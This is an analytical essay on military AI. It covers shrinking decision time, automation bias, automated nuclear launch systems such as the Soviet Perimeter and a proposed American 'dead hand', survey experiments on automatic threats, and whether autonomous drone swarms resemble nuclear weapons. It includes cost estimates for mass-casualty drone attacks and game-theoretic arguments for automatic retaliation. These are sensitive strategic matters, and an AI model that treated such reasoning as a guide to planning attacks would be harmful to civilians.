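Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sensors detect an attack 25 minutes before the warheads arrive. If checking the alarm takes 8 minutes and launching takes 5, the leader has 12 minutes to decide. If better computers cut the checking to 2 minutes, the leader has 18. Faster computers need not lead to faster launches, because a leader gains almost nothing by retaliating before the deadline, and waiting may reveal that the alarm was false. A country with a secure second strike can ignore the deadline, because it can still retaliate after being hit.

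Late warning threatens decision time more than fast software does. Singer says leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check an attack and weigh a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons could reduce this to less than 10 minutes. The target detects these weapons later because they can steer around sensors and defences, though they don't fly much faster than ballistic missiles. In the example, checking and launching would take 13 minutes, so with only 12 minutes' warning the leader would have to decide before the check was finished. The faster computers would give the leader 5 minutes, but only if people trusted a two-minute check by machine.

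This objection works only where a weapon takes longer to arrive than a person needs to think. Rough travel times differ enormously:

| Attack | Time to arrive |
|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile over 10,000 km | About 30 minutes |
| Small drone at 100 km/h over 10 km | 6 minutes |
| Anti-ship missile at 300 metres per second over 25 km | About 80 seconds |
| Network traffic between continents | About a tenth of a second |
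| Laser beam over 10 km | About 30 millionths of a second |

Short-range combat is therefore an exception, particularly when two swarms are already close together. Cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, are also exceptions, though the table exaggerates their speed. A laser usually has to stay on its target for several seconds to burn through it. A serious cyber attack can take months to prepare, but once it is ready, the defender may have no time to consult anyone.

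Most such fights would be too small to amount to a war, but they could interfere with the slower decisions that leaders make about war. Suppose a program defending a military network responds to an intrusion by disabling the computers it came from, and those computers, like Westland's radar station, also carry warnings of attack. Some countries mix nuclear and conventional command systems, so their leaders could misread such a loss, although no war is known to have started this way. The leaders would still have minutes to decide whether to launch their missiles, but they would have lost some of the information they need to decide well.

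### How much is left to decide

The simplest answer to the historical sceptics is that past wars are weak evidence about weapons that did not exist at the time. Even if none of Lindley's 79 wars was accidental, and future wars resembled past ones, the true share of wars that are accidental could still be nearly 4%. Future wars may well be different. Singer himself expects rival military AI systems to first interact in a live crisis.

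This answer damages Reiter's argument most, because it rests on a count of past wars. Blainey and Trachtenberg can reply that their arguments are about motives, which new weapons don't remove. Blainey's reply is fair as far as how wars begin. Trachtenberg's argument is more vulnerable to speed, because it depends on leaders making concessions as the danger grows, and in a flash war they might not notice the danger in time.

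A second answer is that a leader can decide freely but act on mistaken beliefs. Blainey himself thought that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger. *The Past and Future of War* argues that the largest wars among great powers are rarely started by choice and arise from misjudging others' strength or resolve. These positions are closer than they sound, because a leader who misjudges an enemy can still choose to attack it. Such mistakes may have become more common. In Lindley's data, countries that started wars won 73% of them in the 19th century but only 33% after 1945. He takes this as a sign of worse judgement, though stalemates also count as failures to win.

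AI could make an enemy's strength harder to judge, since a government can count ships and warheads but cannot easily tell how good a rival's software is. It could also make people less likely to notice mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people an automated aid for a monitoring task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it.

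The participants were not heads of state, and the article argues that training and experience can reduce this bias. It also warns against too little trust, since a good system might expose a false alarm. Still, the sceptics have not really rebutted this answer. Singer accepts it and thinks AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. Blainey's theory does little to rebut it, since the theory explains why a false picture is dangerous. Extra minutes before a missile lands help only if the leader can consult a source that does not share the same error.

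The remaining answer is that clashes short of war can push leaders toward starting one. In the earlier example, Westland did better to strike first once it put the chance of an attack from Eastland above 60%. Suppose it puts the chance at 20% one evening. Overnight, the two countries' drones fight a battle that neither government ordered, and by morning Westland's ministers put the chance at 65%. They meet, argue, and order a strike. The ministers still make the decision, but the drone battle has made striking first look like the safer choice.

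The sceptics have a better reply here, because governments stop most armed disputes before they become wars. One of the databases Lindley used contains about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, roughly 29 for every war on his list. But many of these disputes never went beyond threats, and people controlled the pace of nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether ministers would stop disputes as often if they first heard of them after several ships had already been sunk.

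## The argument that automatic retaliation makes threats believable

The sceptics assume that leaders want to keep the decision on war for themselves. Some nuclear strategists saw a reason to give that decision to a machine, since an enemy cannot frighten a machine into backing down the way it can frighten a leader.

### Why a threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe

Suppose Eastland and Westland both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. Westland threatens to destroy Eastland if Eastland's troops seize a small island in the river, and they seize it anyway. Westland's leaders can now give up the island or start a war that will kill most of their own people. Despite their threat, they have every reason to give up the island, and Eastland's leaders knew that when they sent the troops.

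Some threats are believable on their own. In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 chapter, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. But even a threat to avenge a nuclear attack on one's own country can look doubtful. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1960 that a president whose anger had time to cool would see that revenge could not undo the damage. Wohlstetter (2010) includes the passage in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of Kahn's writings.

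Threats that serve conquest are harder still to believe. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite this as a standard example used by scholars who think nuclear blackmail rarely works.

### Tying one's hands, or leaving something to chance

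One of Schelling's answers was hand-tying, or making a threat believable by giving up the power to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window cannot swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This fails if the other driver doesn't see him do it or has just thrown out his own wheel.

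Schelling's military example was an army that burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. He thought the same logic could apply to nuclear war. He wrote that it would not be crazy for the United States to bind itself to carry out a threat, if it could, provided that the Soviets understood the consequences and had control over themselves. But he doubted that anyone would believe such a commitment. The Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

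Leaders have tried to make retaliation seem automatic with words alone. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin: "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles able to hit Washington at the time. In October 1962 President Kennedy promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile from Cuba struck any country in the Western hemisphere. This contradicted Kennedy's policy of matching the response to the provocation, but Schelling thought the statement alone must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

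Pre-delegation goes further, because it actually gives someone else the authority. During the 1964 presidential campaign, some Americans proposed letting commanders overseas decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think this had happened. But commanders can hesitate too, because a person still has to choose to start a nuclear war, however far down the ranks a government passes the authority.

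Schelling's other answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still do something that could lead to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that the island is worth 2 to Eastland and 5 to Westland. Nobody would believe that Westland would choose to lose 1,000 to save 5. But Westland could send warships close to the island, creating a 0.3% chance that the confrontation escalates to nuclear war. That risk amounts to an average loss of 3 for each side. Westland would rather accept it than lose the island, while Eastland would do better to leave.

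In this example, any risk between 0.2% and 0.5% would work, and the country that cares more about the island wins. But the risk has to be real, and it adds up. If the two countries ran a 0.3% risk in each of ten crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 3%.

An automatic launch system could make threats believable in both ways. If it is certain to fire when an enemy crosses a line, its owner cannot back down. If people suspect it might malfunction, it also adds a risk that neither side controls.

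### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union built the best-known real system of this kind, Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation.

In the usual account, a person had to activate Perimeter, which then monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter also had its own missiles, which would transmit launch codes to the surviving nuclear forces, according to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

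So Perimeter delegated launch authority to a human officer in advance, and a machine determined when that authority took effect. The officer could refuse to launch, at least in principle, but he would have had little information besides the system's report that bombs had exploded and communications from Moscow had stopped.

People agree that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, but they disagree about how automatic it was. Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* and Schwartz and Horowitz both describe an official who makes the final decision. War on the Rocks mentions no such person and describes a loss of contact leading directly to the launch of the command missiles. Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved, and Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, cites Russian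 media reports that it uses some form of artificial intelligence. Russia benefits if its enemies believe such reports, whether or not the reports are true.

A system like this can make a false alarm less dangerous. If Soviet computers reported incoming missiles, leaders who thought the missiles would destroy their power to retaliate would have to decide within minutes whether to launch on warning. If they trusted Perimeter, they could wait to see whether anything exploded. The system would do nothing after a false alarm, because there would be no explosions, but retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leaders were dead.

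The benefit depends on the system waiting for physical evidence, and even that isn't foolproof. One nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or a terrorist, might set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership at the same time, leaving the officer in the bunker as the only safeguard.

### The case for an American version

Two American nuclear specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed an automated system for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. Missiles from submarines take about 15 minutes to arrive, half as long as land-based ones. A RAND engineer they quote estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning.

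They considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive an attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed an imminent attack. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally short of time, in the hope that everyone would negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in all three and suggested a system in which the president chooses responses in advance and artificial intelligence detects an attack, picks the matching response and orders it.

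Their follow-up article in War on the Rocks, five years later, explains how this might work. In peacetime, a new president and advisers would choose a response to each of many possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the choice that fitted it best. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. During a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy. For each task given to artificial intelligence, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and a person would step in if they didn't.

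Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving artificial intelligence (AI) the authority to decide. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, had described their original proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. Both descriptions are partly right, because the president would set the rule in advance, as the crew of a Harpy does, but software would judge whether the facts fitted it. The software would have to judge whether an attack was really happening, which may be the hardest question in a nuclear crisis.

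The main weakness is that the American system, in automatic mode, would launch on warning of incoming weapons, with no one to question the warning. Perimeter was somewhat reassuring because, on the usual account, it waited for explosions.

Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they made different mistakes. If each of three algorithms wrongly reported an attack in one test out of 100, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a million tests. If the same unusual signals fooled all three, they could be wrong together once in 100 tests. All three would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, so they might well pick up the same errors.

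Even people who wanted more military AI were unenthusiastic about the proposal. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. Asked whether America needed a dead hand, he answered, "No. We do not." Klare, who reports the remark, adds that software cannot use a sense of the political moment to judge what an enemy intends.

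Lowther and McGiffin conceded in 2019 that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and would ease the shortage of time only slightly. They also said that their main concern was not which remedy America chose. Their best argument is that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision without practice. But manual mode and a few rehearsals would deal with that. Automatic mode adds something only if the president cannot respond in time, and a president does not have to decide within six minutes whether to launch missiles from hidden submarines. Clear rules about who takes over if the president dies would cover many of the remaining cases.

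### Testing the idea on voters and members of parliament

No government is known to have used an automatic launch system to coerce an enemy, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain and published them in the journal *International Organization* in January 2026.

Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

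In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, he announces that a computer will make it, and that artificial intelligence will automatically launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support Britain joining such an attack.

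The first two experiments used members of the public, each of whom read one version. For the second, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third used only 117 members of parliament, so each MP read both versions, in random order, with the milder wording.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
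|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for defying Putin? | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

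In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version, but between 42% and 47% supported defying him. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or what people thought about military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat pushed those answers close to their limits.

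The MPs were less willing to fight when the threat was automatic, although on average they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

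Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", and in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they describe the effects as "meaningful but modest". The shift among MPs amounts to about ten people. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in 50. The finding that the public believes automatic threats more is stronger, since it appeared in two separate samples and held under the milder wording. But the respondents were answering a questionnaire, and most MPs would have no direct part in such a decision.

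The results also don't show which of Schelling's mechanisms was at work. The public thought an automatic system was more likely both to fire if NATO crossed the line, which fits hand-tying, and to fire by mistake, which fits the threat that leaves something to chance.

### Why an aggressor might want one

If automation makes threats more believable, it does so whatever their purpose. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate for an attack on itself. In the Estonian scenario, Russia uses automation to protect a conquest. It seizes the territory, switches on the automated system and leaves NATO to choose between accepting the loss and risking nuclear war. The public experiments suggest that this might harm the aggressor less than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected, because people who read about the automatic threat were no more in favor of rearming than the other participants.

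Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would still refuse to take such a risk. They think a government would be more tempted if it were losing a conventional war or feared that its enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike. Their suggested remedies include more secure second-strike forces and a treaty against automatic launch. Secure second-strike forces would remove a defensive reason to automate, but they would do little to dissuade a government that wanted automatic launch for blackmail.

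Kahn saw a similar problem with any threat of all-out war over small provocations. If such a threat is credible, he wrote, it is "too dangerous to be lived with", and if it isn't, allies will not rely on it. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. An automatic system might meet the first four criteria, but making it more inexorable also makes it harder to control.

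### Secrecy, error and a second machine

A deterrent works only on an enemy who knows about it. Moscow did not announce Perimeter, and the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair brought it to wide public attention only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Lowther and McGiffin say that once Washington learned of the system, it responded by signalling that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, but they don't give a date. Even if American leaders didn't know about Perimeter, it could have reassured Soviet leaders enough to make them wait during a false alarm.

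Announcing a machine isn't enough either. A government would not show an enemy its launch software, for fear of revealing a weakness, and it could lie about having the machine to get the benefit without the danger. Enemies would have good reason to suspect a lie, since leaders rarely like giving up control. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the order. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an enemy may back down if it thinks the machine might be real. This is plausible, but their surveys did not vary the amount of doubt.

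Errors are a more serious objection. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whoever launched it, so the last chance to correct a mistake comes before launch. Older American procedures for bombers left time to correct a mistake after takeoff. According to a 1958 news report that Kahn discussed, crews could fly to a holding point but needed a further, unmistakable order from the president to go on to their targets. If the radio failed, they would not attack. Perimeter, by contrast, treated silence as evidence that the leaders were dead.

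An override would make an automatic system safer, but an enemy might then expect the owner to use the override and give "one more chance". Removing it strengthens the threat but leaves nobody able to stop a mistake. The second British experiment suggests that the trade-off may be less strict, because the public still found the threat more credible when the text no longer said that a computer would have the final decision. Perhaps people don't look closely at who could switch the machine off, though a rival government's intelligence service probably would.

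The objections are stronger when both sides have such machines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of Eastland deliberately launching a nuclear attack is 0.5% a year, and that an automatic system in Westland would cut it to 0.1%. If the system has a 0.2% chance of firing by mistake each year, the total risk falls to about 0.3%, so Westland is safer. Eastland then installs an identical system. If Westland never intended to attack, Eastland's system prevents nothing and adds another 0.2%. The total risk is back to about 0.5%, and most of it now comes from machines firing by mistake. Nobody knows the real figures, so a government could not be confident that even the first system had made it safer.

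The second machine also makes each mistake worse. If Westland's system fires in error, real warheads explode in Eastland, and Eastland's system retaliates as designed. If people were in charge, somebody in Westland might telephone to explain, and somebody in Eastland might hold back.

Two automatic threats can coexist peacefully for a long time if each is triggered only by an attack on the country that made it, but not if both cover the same territory. If NATO had programmed its own forces to strike any army that invaded Estonia, the invasion would have triggered NATO's machine and NATO's strike would have triggered Russia's, with both following the rules their governments had announced.

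## The comparison between autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

An automatic launch system would control nuclear weapons, but most autonomous weapons carry only enough explosive to destroy a vehicle or radar, or to kill a few people. Scientists and diplomats have still compared them to the atomic bomb for more than a decade. Some compare the number of people the weapons could kill, while others compare how crises unfold or how governments might control the weapons. The comparison works better for some of these purposes than for others.

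### From a third revolution to an "Oppenheimer moment"

The comparison reached a wide audience in July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in their field. The letter, which has more than 34,000 signatures, repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. DW reported that more than 100 leaders of AI and robotics companies used the phrase again in a later letter timed for a United Nations meeting.

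In the letter that made the comparison famous, researchers used nuclear arms to convey how much autonomous weapons would change war. But because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would require no expensive or rare raw materials, the researchers expected them to become as common as Kalashnikov rifles and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. As models for control, they pointed to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported, and to the treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, which physicists had supported.

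Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote back to Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, that he disagreed with its arguments but shared its aim because autonomous weapons would end up as weapons of mass destruction. In an interview with the AI company Zeta Alpha, he described radio-controlled quadcopters he had bought for his children in China, which were an inch across and cost about $2.50 each. If such a machine could carry a weapon and find a victim by itself, somebody could launch huge numbers of them. Robotic tanks worry him less because, he told Breaking Defense, a tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

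Diplomats tend to compare the present moment to the development of the atomic bomb, rather than compare the weapons themselves. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna for about 1,000 people from more than 140 countries. Its closing summary, quoted in Al Arabiya's *Vienna conference urges establishment of rules to regulate AI weapons* (2024), called the issue "our generation's 'Oppenheimer moment'", after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The organisers wanted support for a binding international agreement. Within a year people were using the phrase for AI in general, as Maigné reported from a United Nations conference in Geneva in *AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'*.

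The comparison came up again in Geneva in November 2026. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* quotes Magnus Lovold of Lex International, a philanthropic fund, who warned that rules would be harder to establish once the weapons had spread. The headline was premature. Early the next morning, states agreed to spend two years drafting a text, according to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Lovold's warning about timing could be right even if autonomous weapons have little else in common with nuclear ones.

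### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons may be claiming that autonomous weapons can kill as many people, that they put governments under the same pressures in a crisis, or that the same kind of control would work. Each of these claims can be true without the others. Biological weapons, for example, might kill as many people as nuclear weapons, but inspectors could not find them by counting missile silos.

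| Property | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction by one weapon | Up to hundreds of thousands of dead in a city | Usually one target |
| Destruction by many together | Hundreds of millions of dead | A city's population in theory, nothing close in practice |
| Cost | Roughly $5 million for an American bomb, $50 million for a missile with three warheads | From about $100 for an imagined small drone to millions for a ship's gun |
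| Scarce materials | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | None for a simple drone |
| What an inspector can see | Reactors, enrichment plants, silos, bombers | The hardware, but not what the software allows it to do |
| Holders | Nine states | Dozens of states, if automatic ship defences count |
| Civilian uses | Power and medicine, mostly without bomb-grade material | Nearly every component is in everyday use |
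| Who decides to use one | Usually a head of state | Often a local commander |
| Mutual deterrence | Strong between states with a second strike | Weak so far |

The first three rows concern destruction, the next four largely determine what kind of control could work, and the last two matter most in a crisis.

### Ten million drones a year

Russell's argument depends on the weapons not needing pilots. An army with 200,000 remotely piloted drones and 2,000 pilots can attack with only about 2,000 drones at once, but if the drones choose their own targets, a few people can launch all of them. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls this scalability. Rifles are cheap too, but they don't scale this way because each one needs somebody to fire it. Engineers made nuclear bombs more destructive by increasing their yield from kilotons to megatons, and an army could make a swarm more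 destructive by adding drones.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated what such an attack might cost. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set out his figures in a chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. He assumed that a small lethal drone would cost $100, that half the drones would hit someone, and that delivering them would double the price:

*cost = (casualties ÷ success rate) × price per drone × 2*

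Aguirre estimates that a drone attack causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile costs about $48.5 million with three warheads, each of which could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and his co-authors conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Aguirre's estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. If a drone cost $500 and only one in ten hit anybody, the same attack would take a million drones and cost $1 billion.

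Maas and colleagues also doubted that anybody could build enough drones to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years. Consumers bought about 5 million drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues thought an attack on that scale could become possible if all the civilian drone factories switched to weapons, but they did not consider this realistic for the next decade or so.

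War has since changed those numbers. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Ten million is about 120 times as many as Jane's expected the world's armed forces to buy in ten years, although Jane's was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. A Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, quoted in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), expected Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera. The article adds that Ukraine makes even more drones of other types, which cannot be true if Zelensky's total is right. The defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries to the army had grown almost 3.7 times in a year, according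 to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine would produce Aguirre's 200,000 in about a week. Factory capacity therefore no longer rules out an attack with as many casualties as Hiroshima, where at least 140,000 people died. Ukraine's drones kill far fewer than the 5 million people a year they would if half of them each killed someone, because many miss, are jammed, attack vehicles or are used only for surveillance.

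Delivery is still a serious obstacle. If a lorry could carry 200 small drones, an attacker would need 1,000 lorries near the city, while a nuclear attack needs one aircraft or missile. The software is also unproven at anywhere near this scale. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first killings by autonomous drones, in about 2024, when ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) still described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as remotely controlled. But armies can copy software at almost no cost, so although Ukraine needed years to build its factories, a program that worked reliably in ten drones could soon be in a million.

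Drone swarms are still far less destructive than a nuclear war would be. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Killing that many people with drones would take 570 million of them at Aguirre's success rate, or 57 years of Ukraine's current production. Kallenborn, whom Maas and colleagues quote, puts the plausible limit of a swarm's destructiveness at about the level of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, well below that of most modern nuclear weapons.

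Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, doubts that small anti-personnel weapons belong in the same class as nuclear weapons. He said in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* that any weapon can be abused. He is right that nobody has shown the two to be equivalent, but his point about abuse doesn't answer Russell's worry about how many people a handful of attackers could kill.

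Swarms could also be worse than nuclear bombs in one respect, because they can be selective. WGCU describes drones programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater, or everyone who speaks a certain language. A government that would never destroy a city might be willing to kill some of the people in it and leave the buildings standing. This helps explain the claim in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that such weapons may have a much lower threshold for first use.

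### The same pressures with less to fear

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, is more concerned about false alarms than about massacres. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* he points out that several Cold War alarms ended safely because one or a few people decided not to take the next step, whereas machines execute their programs. Scharre had suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" for autonomous systems and keep people in the network as fail-safes. Gubrud replies that people find it hard to stay calm when a machine signals an attack, and that the weapons may have started fighting by the time anyone identifies the error. He also thinks states that can't agree on a simple ban are unlikely to agree on complicated rules. This argument is less convincing, because a government might sacrifice much less by agreeing to keep drones apart than by giving them up.

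The pressure to strike first that Gubrud describes can arise as easily with small weapons as with large ones. In the earlier example, Westland did better to strike first once the chance of an attack passed 60%. Dividing all its losses by 100, to represent a clash of drones over a frontier, leaves the threshold at 60%.

The size of the potential losses affects how willing a government is to enter a crisis. Westland valued the island in the river at 5 and stood to lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, so it would accept at most a 0.5% risk of war to keep the island. If it stood to lose only 10, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. Nuclear weapons give leaders strong reasons to stay out of a confrontation in which they might feel pressure to strike first. Drones may create the same pressure without making leaders as cautious about entering the confrontation.

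In *AI regulators fear getting drowned out by hype of wars* (Defense News, 2024), Natasha Bajema of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says that disposable drones could encourage riskier behaviour. Shooting one down would probably provoke a weaker response than shooting down a crewed plane, but nobody knows exactly what would trigger escalation. She also calls the competition over autonomy the most intense since the race for nuclear weapons.

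Mistakes with drones would normally do less damage than mistakes with nuclear weapons, but that advantage disappears if the fighting draws in nuclear forces. Maas and colleagues think military AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe by interacting with nuclear weapons than through swarms. If drones appear to threaten a country's missile submarines, its leaders face an actual nuclear crisis rather than something analogous to one.

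### What an inspector would look for

Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, argued against nuclear-style control in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He was defending his government's opposition to a ban, but his argument deserves attention regardless.

Ford begins with the definition of an autonomous weapon, and sees a continuum with no obvious point at which to begin a ban. Some sea mines detect a particular submarine by its sound, some shells scan the ground for the shape of a tank, and the Phalanx fires by itself. The pilot of a modern fighter makes the final decision to fire but knows about most targets only through software. Ford suggests that people's judgement in designing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control at the moment it fires.

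Even if states agreed on a definition, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector could conclude that a weapon with no radio link must act alone, but if it had a two-way link, the inspector would have to understand its software. Ford had heard proposals for an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which every country would submit the source code of its weapons. He doubts that any country would hand over the code for its best weapons, or that the agency could check it properly and protect it from theft. A government could withhold some code, or change a program the day after it passed inspection. It could also leave the weapon's software unaltered and have a computer elsewhere, instead of a person, approve its requests to fire.

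Ford thinks a ban on autonomous weapons without inspections would bind only scrupulous governments. Russia and Syria used chemical weapons even though both belong to a treaty that provides for inspections. He makes the same complaint about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Activists can pressure democracies but not Moscow or Beijing, so a successful campaign might disarm only one side.

Ford makes a very strong case against checking software. His point about scrupulous governments is weaker, because he acknowledges that the United States observes the ban on biological weapons, which has never had an inspection system. A state may give up a weapon that others keep if that weapon is of little use to it. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because many armies find them useful. Even so, a norm can influence states that reject the treaty. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified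 the landmine ban but gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks.

In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to Russell, the political scientist Robert Trager proposes following nuclear non-proliferation and limiting the weapons' spread instead of banning them, since the major powers won't give up an important military technology. This takes those powers' interests seriously, but nuclear non-proliferation relies heavily on control of uranium and plutonium. It also began when few states had the bomb, whereas more than a dozen countries are already developing advanced autonomous weapons, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the Stanford International Policy Review, warns that states that remember how the nuclear "haves" kept their privileges may hurry to develop such weapons before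 any rules are fixed. Trager's approach might suit advanced systems that need scarce expertise and large computers to develop, but it would do little about simple drones.

### What 43 works used the comparison for

Several of these objections also appear in the debate about whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI.

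Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of a powerful technology, such as physicists' attempts to keep research on fission secret. Others deal with international security and strategy, including deterrence, or with international institutions and agreements. A newer group draws on nuclear power stations for lessons in domestic safety regulation, such as requiring a developer to show that a system is safe.

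Critics of these proposals, among whom Hatz counts Scharre, say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. As Hatz summarises their arguments, AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and quick to change. Private companies dominate its development, and people disagree about its dangers, whereas after Hiroshima everyone could see what an atomic bomb did. Hatz reports that Scharre and Megan Lamberth still favour arms control for specific military uses of AI that rivals would want to restrict and could check.

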